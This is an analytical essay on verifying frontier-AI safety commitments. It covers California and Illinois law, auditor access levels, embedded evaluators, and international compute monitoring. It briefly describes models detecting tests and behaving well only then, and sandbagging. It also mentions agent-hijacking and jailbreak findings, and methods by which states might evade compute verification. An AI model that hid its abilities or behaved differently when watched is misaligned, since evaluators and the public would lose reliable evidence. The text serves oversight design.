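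SB 53's maximum fine is small, at $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large. A company that expected to gain $5 million from one false statement would not be deterred by that fine even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's AI Act, which also allows fines for giving the Commission misleading information, sets a maximum of €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. In California, the threat of lost customers and investor lawsuits probably matters more than the fine.

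Someone still has to discover a developer's false statements, and its employees are most likely to know about them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If a dismissed employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

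But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who works on training runs and notices that a safety test never took place may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but this protection is weaker if the company's conduct is dangerous and legal. A drafter who relies on whistleblowers instead of inspectors should therefore protect everyone who might see the breach, including contractors.

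Later events expose some lies. If a company reports that its model refuses to write malicious software, thousands of users can test that claim on the day of release. If it reports that its test agents cannot reach the internet, it can be proved wrong when those agents break into another company's systems. SB 53 helps by requiring developers to keep the unredacted version of any published document for five years, so that an investigator can later compare what a company knew with what it published. A company takes much less risk by lying about an unreleased model or a skipped test, because events outside the company may never contradict the lie.

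### A promise that its author withdrew

A company can also publish a promise honestly, keep it for a while and then withdraw it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

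Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others with weaker safeguards carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic was describing its own position in the prisoner's dilemma from the first test. The argument has some merit, but it also means that the original pledge was weakest in the situation Anthropic wrote it for, when stopping would be expensive and rivals would not stop.

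The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, under which companies would develop a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". These changes are hard to reconcile with that commitment, although each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them.

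No auditor could have caught a breach here, because Anthropic changed its policy openly. Publication worked as intended, in that critics could compare the old text with the new one and object. But it could not hold the company to the old text, and neither would SB 53. Under that law, a large developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore operate under the weaker rules for most of a month before anyone outside knew.

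An agreement can require companies to give notice before weakening a safety promise, so that anyone relying on it has time to adjust. The INF Treaty required a party to give six months' notice of withdrawal, which gave the other side time to prepare. A clause on safety policies could require 90 days' public notice, with an exception for urgent security changes.

### When a disclosure needs an auditor

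A disclosure needs an auditor when others will limit their own actions because they rely on it. Until then, a false statement may mislead readers, but nobody has given up an advantage or a precaution because of it.

Suppose a company announces that it has postponed a large training run, and a competitor postpones its own run at a cost of $200 million in lost sales. If there is a 10% chance that the announcement is false, the competitor wastes $20 million on average. It would therefore gain up to $20 million from an audit certain to expose the lie beforehand, not counting any secrets the audit might reveal. The competitor's reliance also gives the first company more to gain from lying, because a false announcement slows a rival. By the first test, a lie must therefore be more likely to be detected than if nobody acted on the announcement.

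The same reasoning applies to governments. If an official reads a company's risk report only to learn about the technology, penalties and whistleblowers may be enough. But if the official relies on the report to let the company release a model without further tests, an independent person should examine the evidence behind it. One document can contain some statements that need this check and others that don't. For example, SB 53 requires a list of the languages a model supports, which needs no auditor, and a summary of its catastrophic risks, which may well need one.

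Companies can rely on each other's disclosures without signing an agreement. Under Anthropic's revised policy, a decision to pause depends partly on how far ahead of its competitors it is, which it may have to judge from what they publish. A competitor that understated its progress could lead Anthropic to pause when it otherwise wouldn't have.

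## Opening developers to independent evaluation

Evaluators can check a company's disclosures only if the company gives them access, and a company can break its promise to do so. An outright refusal is easy to detect because the evaluators can report it publicly, but partial access is much harder to detect. A company could give evaluators thousands of documents but withhold all information about the one training run that went wrong, and they might never learn that the run took place.

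The drafter of an agreement can expose some of what a company withholds by letting evaluators publish what they asked for and what the company refused. But evaluators can't report what they didn't know to ask about, so the conclusions they can support depend on how much access they have.

### Testing a model from outside

Evaluators with the least access use a released model as an ordinary customer would, giving it questions or tasks and recording what it does. A positive finding is strong evidence. If the model writes a program that breaks into a computer, it has that ability, whatever its developer claims. A negative finding is much weaker evidence. By the sampling formula from the second test, an evaluator who runs 1,000 independent tests still has a 5% chance of seeing no dangerous answer from a model that gives one about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a model that handles ten million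 requests a day would give 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real requests, but a determined attacker may spend weeks looking for wording that works and get a much higher rate.

Outside tests also miss every model that a company uses but doesn't sell. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speedup in Anthropic's progress from 1.7 times to 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

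### Government tests before release

Some companies let government institutes test a model before public release. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. Jailbreaks also got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one the AI Security Institute.

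Government testers may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that no private evaluator does, and they can be persistent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. This is OpenAI's own account of flaws it could repair, so it doesn't show how a company would respond to a finding that threatened a release.

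Such a test is evidence of what one model could do, in one configuration, shortly before release. It can't show whether the company follows its safety policy or what the company does with its other models. The agreements are also voluntary, so a company can decline to submit its next model without breaking the law, and the public may not notice. A clause could require every release announcement to state whether a government institute tested the model, and for how long.

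### What each level of audit can establish

An audit can examine the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor can't exclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
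| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model for a few weeks or months, and some internal documents | We found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take more skill to bring out, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to models' inner workings, samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
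| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, collusion or compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping an agreed restriction, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

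At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They can catch carelessness, such as a release that skipped a required test, but probably not a deliberately hidden training run. By the first test, these levels are enough for promises a company has little reason to break. If a company could win a market by cheating secretly, the agreement needs at least AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify shared safety standards.

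Neither of the top two levels existed when they wrote in January 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies with billions in revenue. Qualified people are scarcer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) reported that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that without technical standards their methods could be inconsistent.

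Even a modest review can find problems that publication alone doesn't fix. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing. For an earlier review, METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. All of that came from the company, so this kind of review is better at finding weak arguments than at uncovering facts the company has hidden.

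Audits also go out of date. A company may change its model the week after the auditors leave, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

### Audits in Illinois and registration in China

Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. Its Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, uses the same size thresholds as California's SB 53. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the state receives the full audit reports and the public gets redacted summaries. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties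 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Republican leader in the state senate complained during the debate that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could serve as one. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

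TechNet has a point, but the larger weakness is that the auditors measure a company mainly against its own safety framework. A company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests that they don't find the audits very threatening. The audit does make it harder for a company to publish a strict framework and quietly ignore it. SB 53 relies mostly on whistleblowers and prosecutors to discover such violations.

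China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, put the state in charge of checking AI services. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard requires companies to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Its list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values". The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results.

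The Chinese check comes before release and mostly concerns the content a model produces for the public. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous system used only inside a laboratory. The Illinois audit covers how a company handles risks from internal use, but the company chooses the auditor. A foreign government would learn little about catastrophic risk from a Chinese registration and not much more from a redacted summary published in Illinois.

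### Embedded evaluators, from pledge to practice

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

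The steps can overlap, but Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Unlike an annual auditor, who comes on a date the company knows and leaves with a sample, an embedded evaluator can be present when managers decide whether to release a model despite a failed test.

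Anthropic committed to the first step itself, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where it does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that staff can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, apart from some excluded subjects. By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include both audits and embedded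 evaluators.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz describes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One assessment concerns reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and another concerns tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
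|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on which staff they can talk to |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only, and a narrower study than METR had proposed |
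| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models in internal use only |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These studies are useful, but they don't amount to employee-like access. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of the idea. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that embedded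 evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements may well satisfy the Accord, which is less demanding than Altman's pledge. The dispute could arise because nobody had defined "employee-like". A firmer clause would list the systems evaluators can use, let them speak privately to any employee, and require the company to log every refusal.

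METR's position at Anthropic is closer to the pledge, but it falls short of AAL-3 because some technical information is off limits. The team is also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. After the Hugging Face attack, METR staff and another researcher had only six days on site at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An agreement should therefore specify staff and time as well as access.

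### When an evaluation misleads

Evaluators may test a different model from the one in use. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release, it warned that a reliable judgement would need experiments on the final version, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Practice has since improved. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and the final launch candidates.

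An agreement can require a company to compute a *hash* of the model it submits, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. An evaluator with access to the company's servers can later compare this hash with that of the model in use. For evaluators who can't see the weights, Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature from the tested model and checking whether the public model matches it. Neither method covers the safeguards around a model. OpenAI (2026) notes that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower these safeguards to measure what the model itself can do. Every result should therefore include a list of the safeguards that were on.

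Even the right model may behave differently during a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Evaluators will then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests. Over 200 tests, the same number as the runs sampled in the earlier audit clause, their chance of seeing any misbehaviour falls from 87% to 18%. A model can also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, called *sandbagging*.

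Evaluators can make tests look more like real work, study records of how a model behaved when employees used it, examine its inner workings, or train it further to bring out a hidden ability. None of these methods is certain to work, and most need more access than a customer has. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before answering, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This reasoning can reveal that a model has noticed a test, but it may not include everything that affects the model's behaviour.

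An evaluator that depends on the developer may also soften its findings. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* discloses that developers have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so they may not invite a harsh critic back.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report much more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other auditors recheck part of their work. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading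 falsely as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI company's safety, but the conflict of interest is much the same. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator assigning the evaluators for fixed terms.

Finally, a sound evaluation does little for the public if the developer controls what gets published. METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving shows the difficulty, although it came from a separate project and not from METR's embedded team. METR had seen unpublished data and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so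 readers learned the conclusions but had to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help others go faster and so increase the danger. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but not from a regulator. A clause could require that the full report go to officials who can keep it secret, and that they say publicly whether the evidence supports the published conclusions.

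The agreement should also limit redactions to categories that the parties define beforehand. Anthropic's agreement with METR does this, and lets METR publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are tighter, since it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

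### Why rival states would keep evaluators out

A company that admits evaluators usually picks people it can sue if they leak its secrets. Its main risk is that a competitor will benefit, and in return it may win over customers or regulators. A state faces a harsher transparency-security trade-off, because it has to assume that a rival's evaluators report to an intelligence service, and no court can undo the disclosure. Even Anthropic, which invited METR in, won't show it the details of its models' architecture. The United States and China are unlikely to show each other more than Anthropic shows METR.

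Each government could use its own evaluators and send the other the results, but the receiver would then have only the sender's word. Privacy-preserving evaluation tries to provide better evidence without giving evaluators the model. One method uses a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't read the data inside. Suppose the United States wants to know whether a Chinese model can help someone make a biological weapon. The two sides would proceed roughly as follows:

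1. They inspect the machine and agree on the program it will run.
2. China loads the model in encrypted form, and the United States does the same with its test questions.
3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and deletes the data.
4. It releases only a pass or a fail, with a digital signature that identifies the program and a hash of the model.

China doesn't reveal the model's weights, and the United States doesn't reveal questions that could help a weapon-maker. Both still have to trust the hardware, but whichever country houses the machine can tamper with it. In 2025 academic researchers with physical access to such machines extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The parties might therefore need to keep the machine in a third country, under joint guard. They would also have to limit the number of tests, because even pass-or-fail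 results leak information. Twenty such results can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20).

Even a perfect enclave would prove only that the model China submitted had passed the evaluation. China could keep a more capable model elsewhere, and to find it, the United States would have to look for the chips used to train it.

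## Limiting training compute and data centres

A limit on training compute is the clearest case for verification, because a developer can hide a model from evaluators but training a large one still occupies thousands of chips for months. The gain from a secret breach is large, since a state that trains a bigger model while its rival holds back may gain a lead that later punishment cannot undo. Training compute is also measurable, because the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run set an upper limit on its total FLOP.

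### Declare, license or prohibit

An agreement can require developers to declare every training run above a compute threshold, obtain a licence before starting one, or refrain from such runs.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four international agreements proposed in 2025 by Anthony Aguirre and by teams led by Ananthi Al Ramiah, Aaron Scher and Andrea Miotti.

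| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Prohibition above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah's team | None given | 10^25 FLOP |
| Scher's team | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti's team | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP |

The compute threshold in the strictest prohibition is a thousandth of that in the loosest. Miotti's team and Aguirre also cap computing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively. A speed limit gives a Verifier time to find a forbidden run before it finishes, because a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years at the lower speed and about 116 days at the higher.

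A duty to declare training runs is the mildest of the three, but it needs more checking than a promise to publish a safety policy, because even truthful declarations cover only the runs that owners were willing to reveal. Owners have the most reason to hide a run that would alarm a rival or bring in monitors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore have the Verifier both check the declared uses of large-scale compute and make sure there are no undeclared ones, either on known chips or at hidden sites.

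Under a licensing system, an authority must decide whether to approve a training run before it starts. It has to examine what the developer plans to train and how, so the developer reveals more than it would in a declaration. A developer that fails to get a licence still has the chips, staff and plans ready to go ahead in secret. Licensing works better between a government and its own companies than between two rival states, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other veto its projects.

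Compliance with a prohibition is easier to judge, because any run above the threshold is a breach whatever its purpose. A prohibition also raises the reward for cheating, since rivals who comply have stopped such runs. Owners of large clusters must still declare what they use their chips for instead. All three duties therefore require the Verifier to search for undeclared runs, and they differ mainly in how much it must learn about the declared ones.

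### A run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a state wants to carry out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Its chips each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 40% of the round figure used earlier for a chip at full speed. The run needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. The state could use 29,000 chips for 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power needed by 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at roughly 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate the run draws about 29 MW and consumes some 70 gigawatt-hours of electricity in all.

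The state might instead divide the chips equally among ten sites.

| | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| Power at each site | 29 MW | 2.9 MW |
| Size of site that satellites reliably detect | Well above it (10 MW) | Well below it |
| Chips missing from the records | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| Total electricity | 70 GWh | 70 GWh |
| Heavy data traffic between sites | None | Continual or frequent |

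Smaller data centres are much harder to pick out. A 10 MW data centre usually has large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW data centre usually has an air-cooled chiller like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 2.9 MW site would probably have one too, since cooling towers rarely pay for themselves below 5 MW. There are also many more small sites to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

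Splitting the training run across ten sites doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. It also requires ten sets of staff and links between the sites, which give intelligence services more to look for.

A state willing to take a year may not need to split the run between sites. About 7,900 chips at a single site could finish it in that time on 7.9 MW, and satellites can't reliably detect a site that small. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 2,900 chips for 100 days, so a cap at that lower level can't depend on finding large buildings from space either.

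### Counting the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use five on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. For three more, it must be allowed into data centres, chip factories or AI developers' offices. The last two, chip location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, depend on an agreement about how manufacturers design the hardware. A Verifier would combine methods from all three groups, starting by counting the chips.

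New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the latest generation. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip's identifier and follow it through packaging and shipping to a data centre. Customs and bank records can then reveal shipments that never reached their declared buyers. If a plant refused tracking, the parties to the agreement could make it halt production.

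Existing chips are harder to count, because nobody registered them centrally when they were sold. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips with no known owner. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the example, they could carry out 34 such runs at once. Some are probably in ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into, but a Verifier can't assume that all of them are.

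### Tying chips to places

A Verifier can't work out where chips are from their owner's name alone. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it was looking just for large sites. An agreement would therefore begin with a registry in which each state lists its AI data centres and the chips in each, and updates the list whenever a chip moves or changes owner.

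Inspectors can check a registry without examining every chip. Suppose a site declares 29,000 chips but its owner has sent 2,900 of them to a secret site. An inspector who picks 30 entries at random and looks for those chips has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector needs to match each chip's identifier to its registry entry, because the owner could otherwise fill the gaps with older chips.

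The owner might also bring the chips back before an announced visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest jointly guarding the exits and pointing cameras at the chips. The START treaty of 1991 let American and Soviet inspectors monitor certain missile plants continuously. Moving AI chips into fewer, larger data centres would leave fewer exits to guard, and companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

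Location tracking could reduce the need for visits. Servers in known places send a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the servers measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A delayed reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method gives only a rough position, and it fails if a state extracts the key and puts it in another device. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against a powerful state.

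### Accounting for chip time

Once a Verifier knows where the chips are, it must still find out what they are doing. Switching them off would avoid this, but they may be running hospitals' software or a large part of the economy. Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, a method that lets permitted work continue. The operator declares what its chips did, the Verifier confirms as much of this as it can, and both then assess whether the unconfirmed time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

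A data centre with 100,000 chips has ten million chip-days available in 100 days. The run in the example needs 2.9 million, so the operator can rule it out by proving how it used just over 71% of its chip-days. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, it has to prove how it used more than 97%. If ten such data centres can pool their unconfirmed chip-days, the figure rises to 99.7%. Small measurement errors therefore matter more as the threshold falls or the number of linked sites grows.

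Inspectors can read activity logs, review code and interview engineers, but an operator may have falsified the logs. *Network monitoring* makes this riskier. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. *Recomputation*, which means repeating a sample of the declared work, then tests whether the operator's account is true. Together the two would work roughly as follows:

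1. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes through it and sends the Verifier only the hashes. The Prover receives a copy of everything sent, so it can confirm that no secrets are leaving.
2. The Prover stores the original data.
3. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover loads the matching data into a separate, guarded computer cluster.
4. That cluster repeats the declared calculations and reports whether the results match.

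If the Prover has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much data the site handles. But the device exists only as a design. It is meant to stop the Prover from sending out the results of secret work, not to stop the work itself, so guards would also have to keep anyone from carrying the trained model out on a disk.

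A check can fail even when nobody has cheated, because the same AI calculation can give slightly different results on different runs and equipment sometimes malfunctions. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a cheater could blame a fault, so the parties need to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that end with a decision about the cause.

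### Checking without reading the code

Recomputation requires the Prover to put its models and code into a machine that the Verifier has helped secure, and a government may refuse to do this. Some other methods reveal less.

*Bandwidth limits* restrict how fast groups of chips can communicate with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones outside it. A group could still answer millions of written questions, because text needs little bandwidth. Training across many groups, however, requires them to exchange adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, which would take almost four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Ordinary training makes many thousands of such adjustments.

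Inspectors could check these limits by looking at cables and network equipment, without waiting for new chips or reading any code. The main drawback is that a limit strict enough to block training might also block legitimate services that produce images or video. A developer can also stay within the limit by compressing the adjustments or exchanging them less often, so the parties would have to revise the limit as training methods improve.

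*Power sensors* measure the electricity that flows into a chip. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 while it was idle or answering requests, then looked for departures from that pattern. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among legitimate work, usually within about three seconds. It was built without examples of training, so a state could not defeat it merely by disguising training in a way its designers had not anticipated.

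The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a cluster of 29,000 behaved the same way, inspectors would receive about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Kimpson used a small model and did not test the monitor against an operator who adapted the disguise to it. The alarm threshold is set from recordings that must contain only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed a little training into them, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training and gave no sign of the failure.

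*Secure hardware* would put the monitor on the chip or next to it. In one version, a small processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens the enclosure. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory, count its operations or block it from joining a large cluster. Secure hardware would give more detailed evidence than a power sensor, but both sides would have to rule out back doors.

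Wasil and colleagues compare automatic reporting by chips to graphics cards that Nvidia designed in 2021 to detect and limit cryptocurrency mining. But within weeks of launching the first of these cards, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit. A state would also try much harder to get around a treaty than gamers and miners did to get around Nvidia's sales policy.

### Searching for what nobody declared

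Monitoring devices in declared data centres can't detect training at undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of these sites to be the first part of a compute agreement to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous training run falls, because every method of finding them relies on signs that get weaker as the sites get smaller.

Satellites are the best tool a country can use on its own to find large data centres. In one test, a program classifying satellite images found every AI data centre above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Inspectors also can't tell from a satellite image whether a data centre is used for AI or for processing bank payments, so they can use the image only to decide where to look.

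Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared images, because the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. But they acknowledge that a state could hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water. The 2.9 MW sites in the example would also resemble many ordinary buildings.

*Power data* can help reveal a data centre because its load hardly changes between day and night, which is unusual for an office or a shop. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have the same pattern, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. A Verifier needs the local electricity company's records, and a state can keep a data centre out of them by placing it inside a power station.

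A cheater may find people harder to control than buildings. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. With 20 people it is 18%, so a cheater is much safer with a small, carefully chosen team. Rewards can make each person more willing to talk. Wasil and colleagues describe an American scheme for financial whistleblowers that paid $83 million to three people who had exposed violations at Merrill Lynch.

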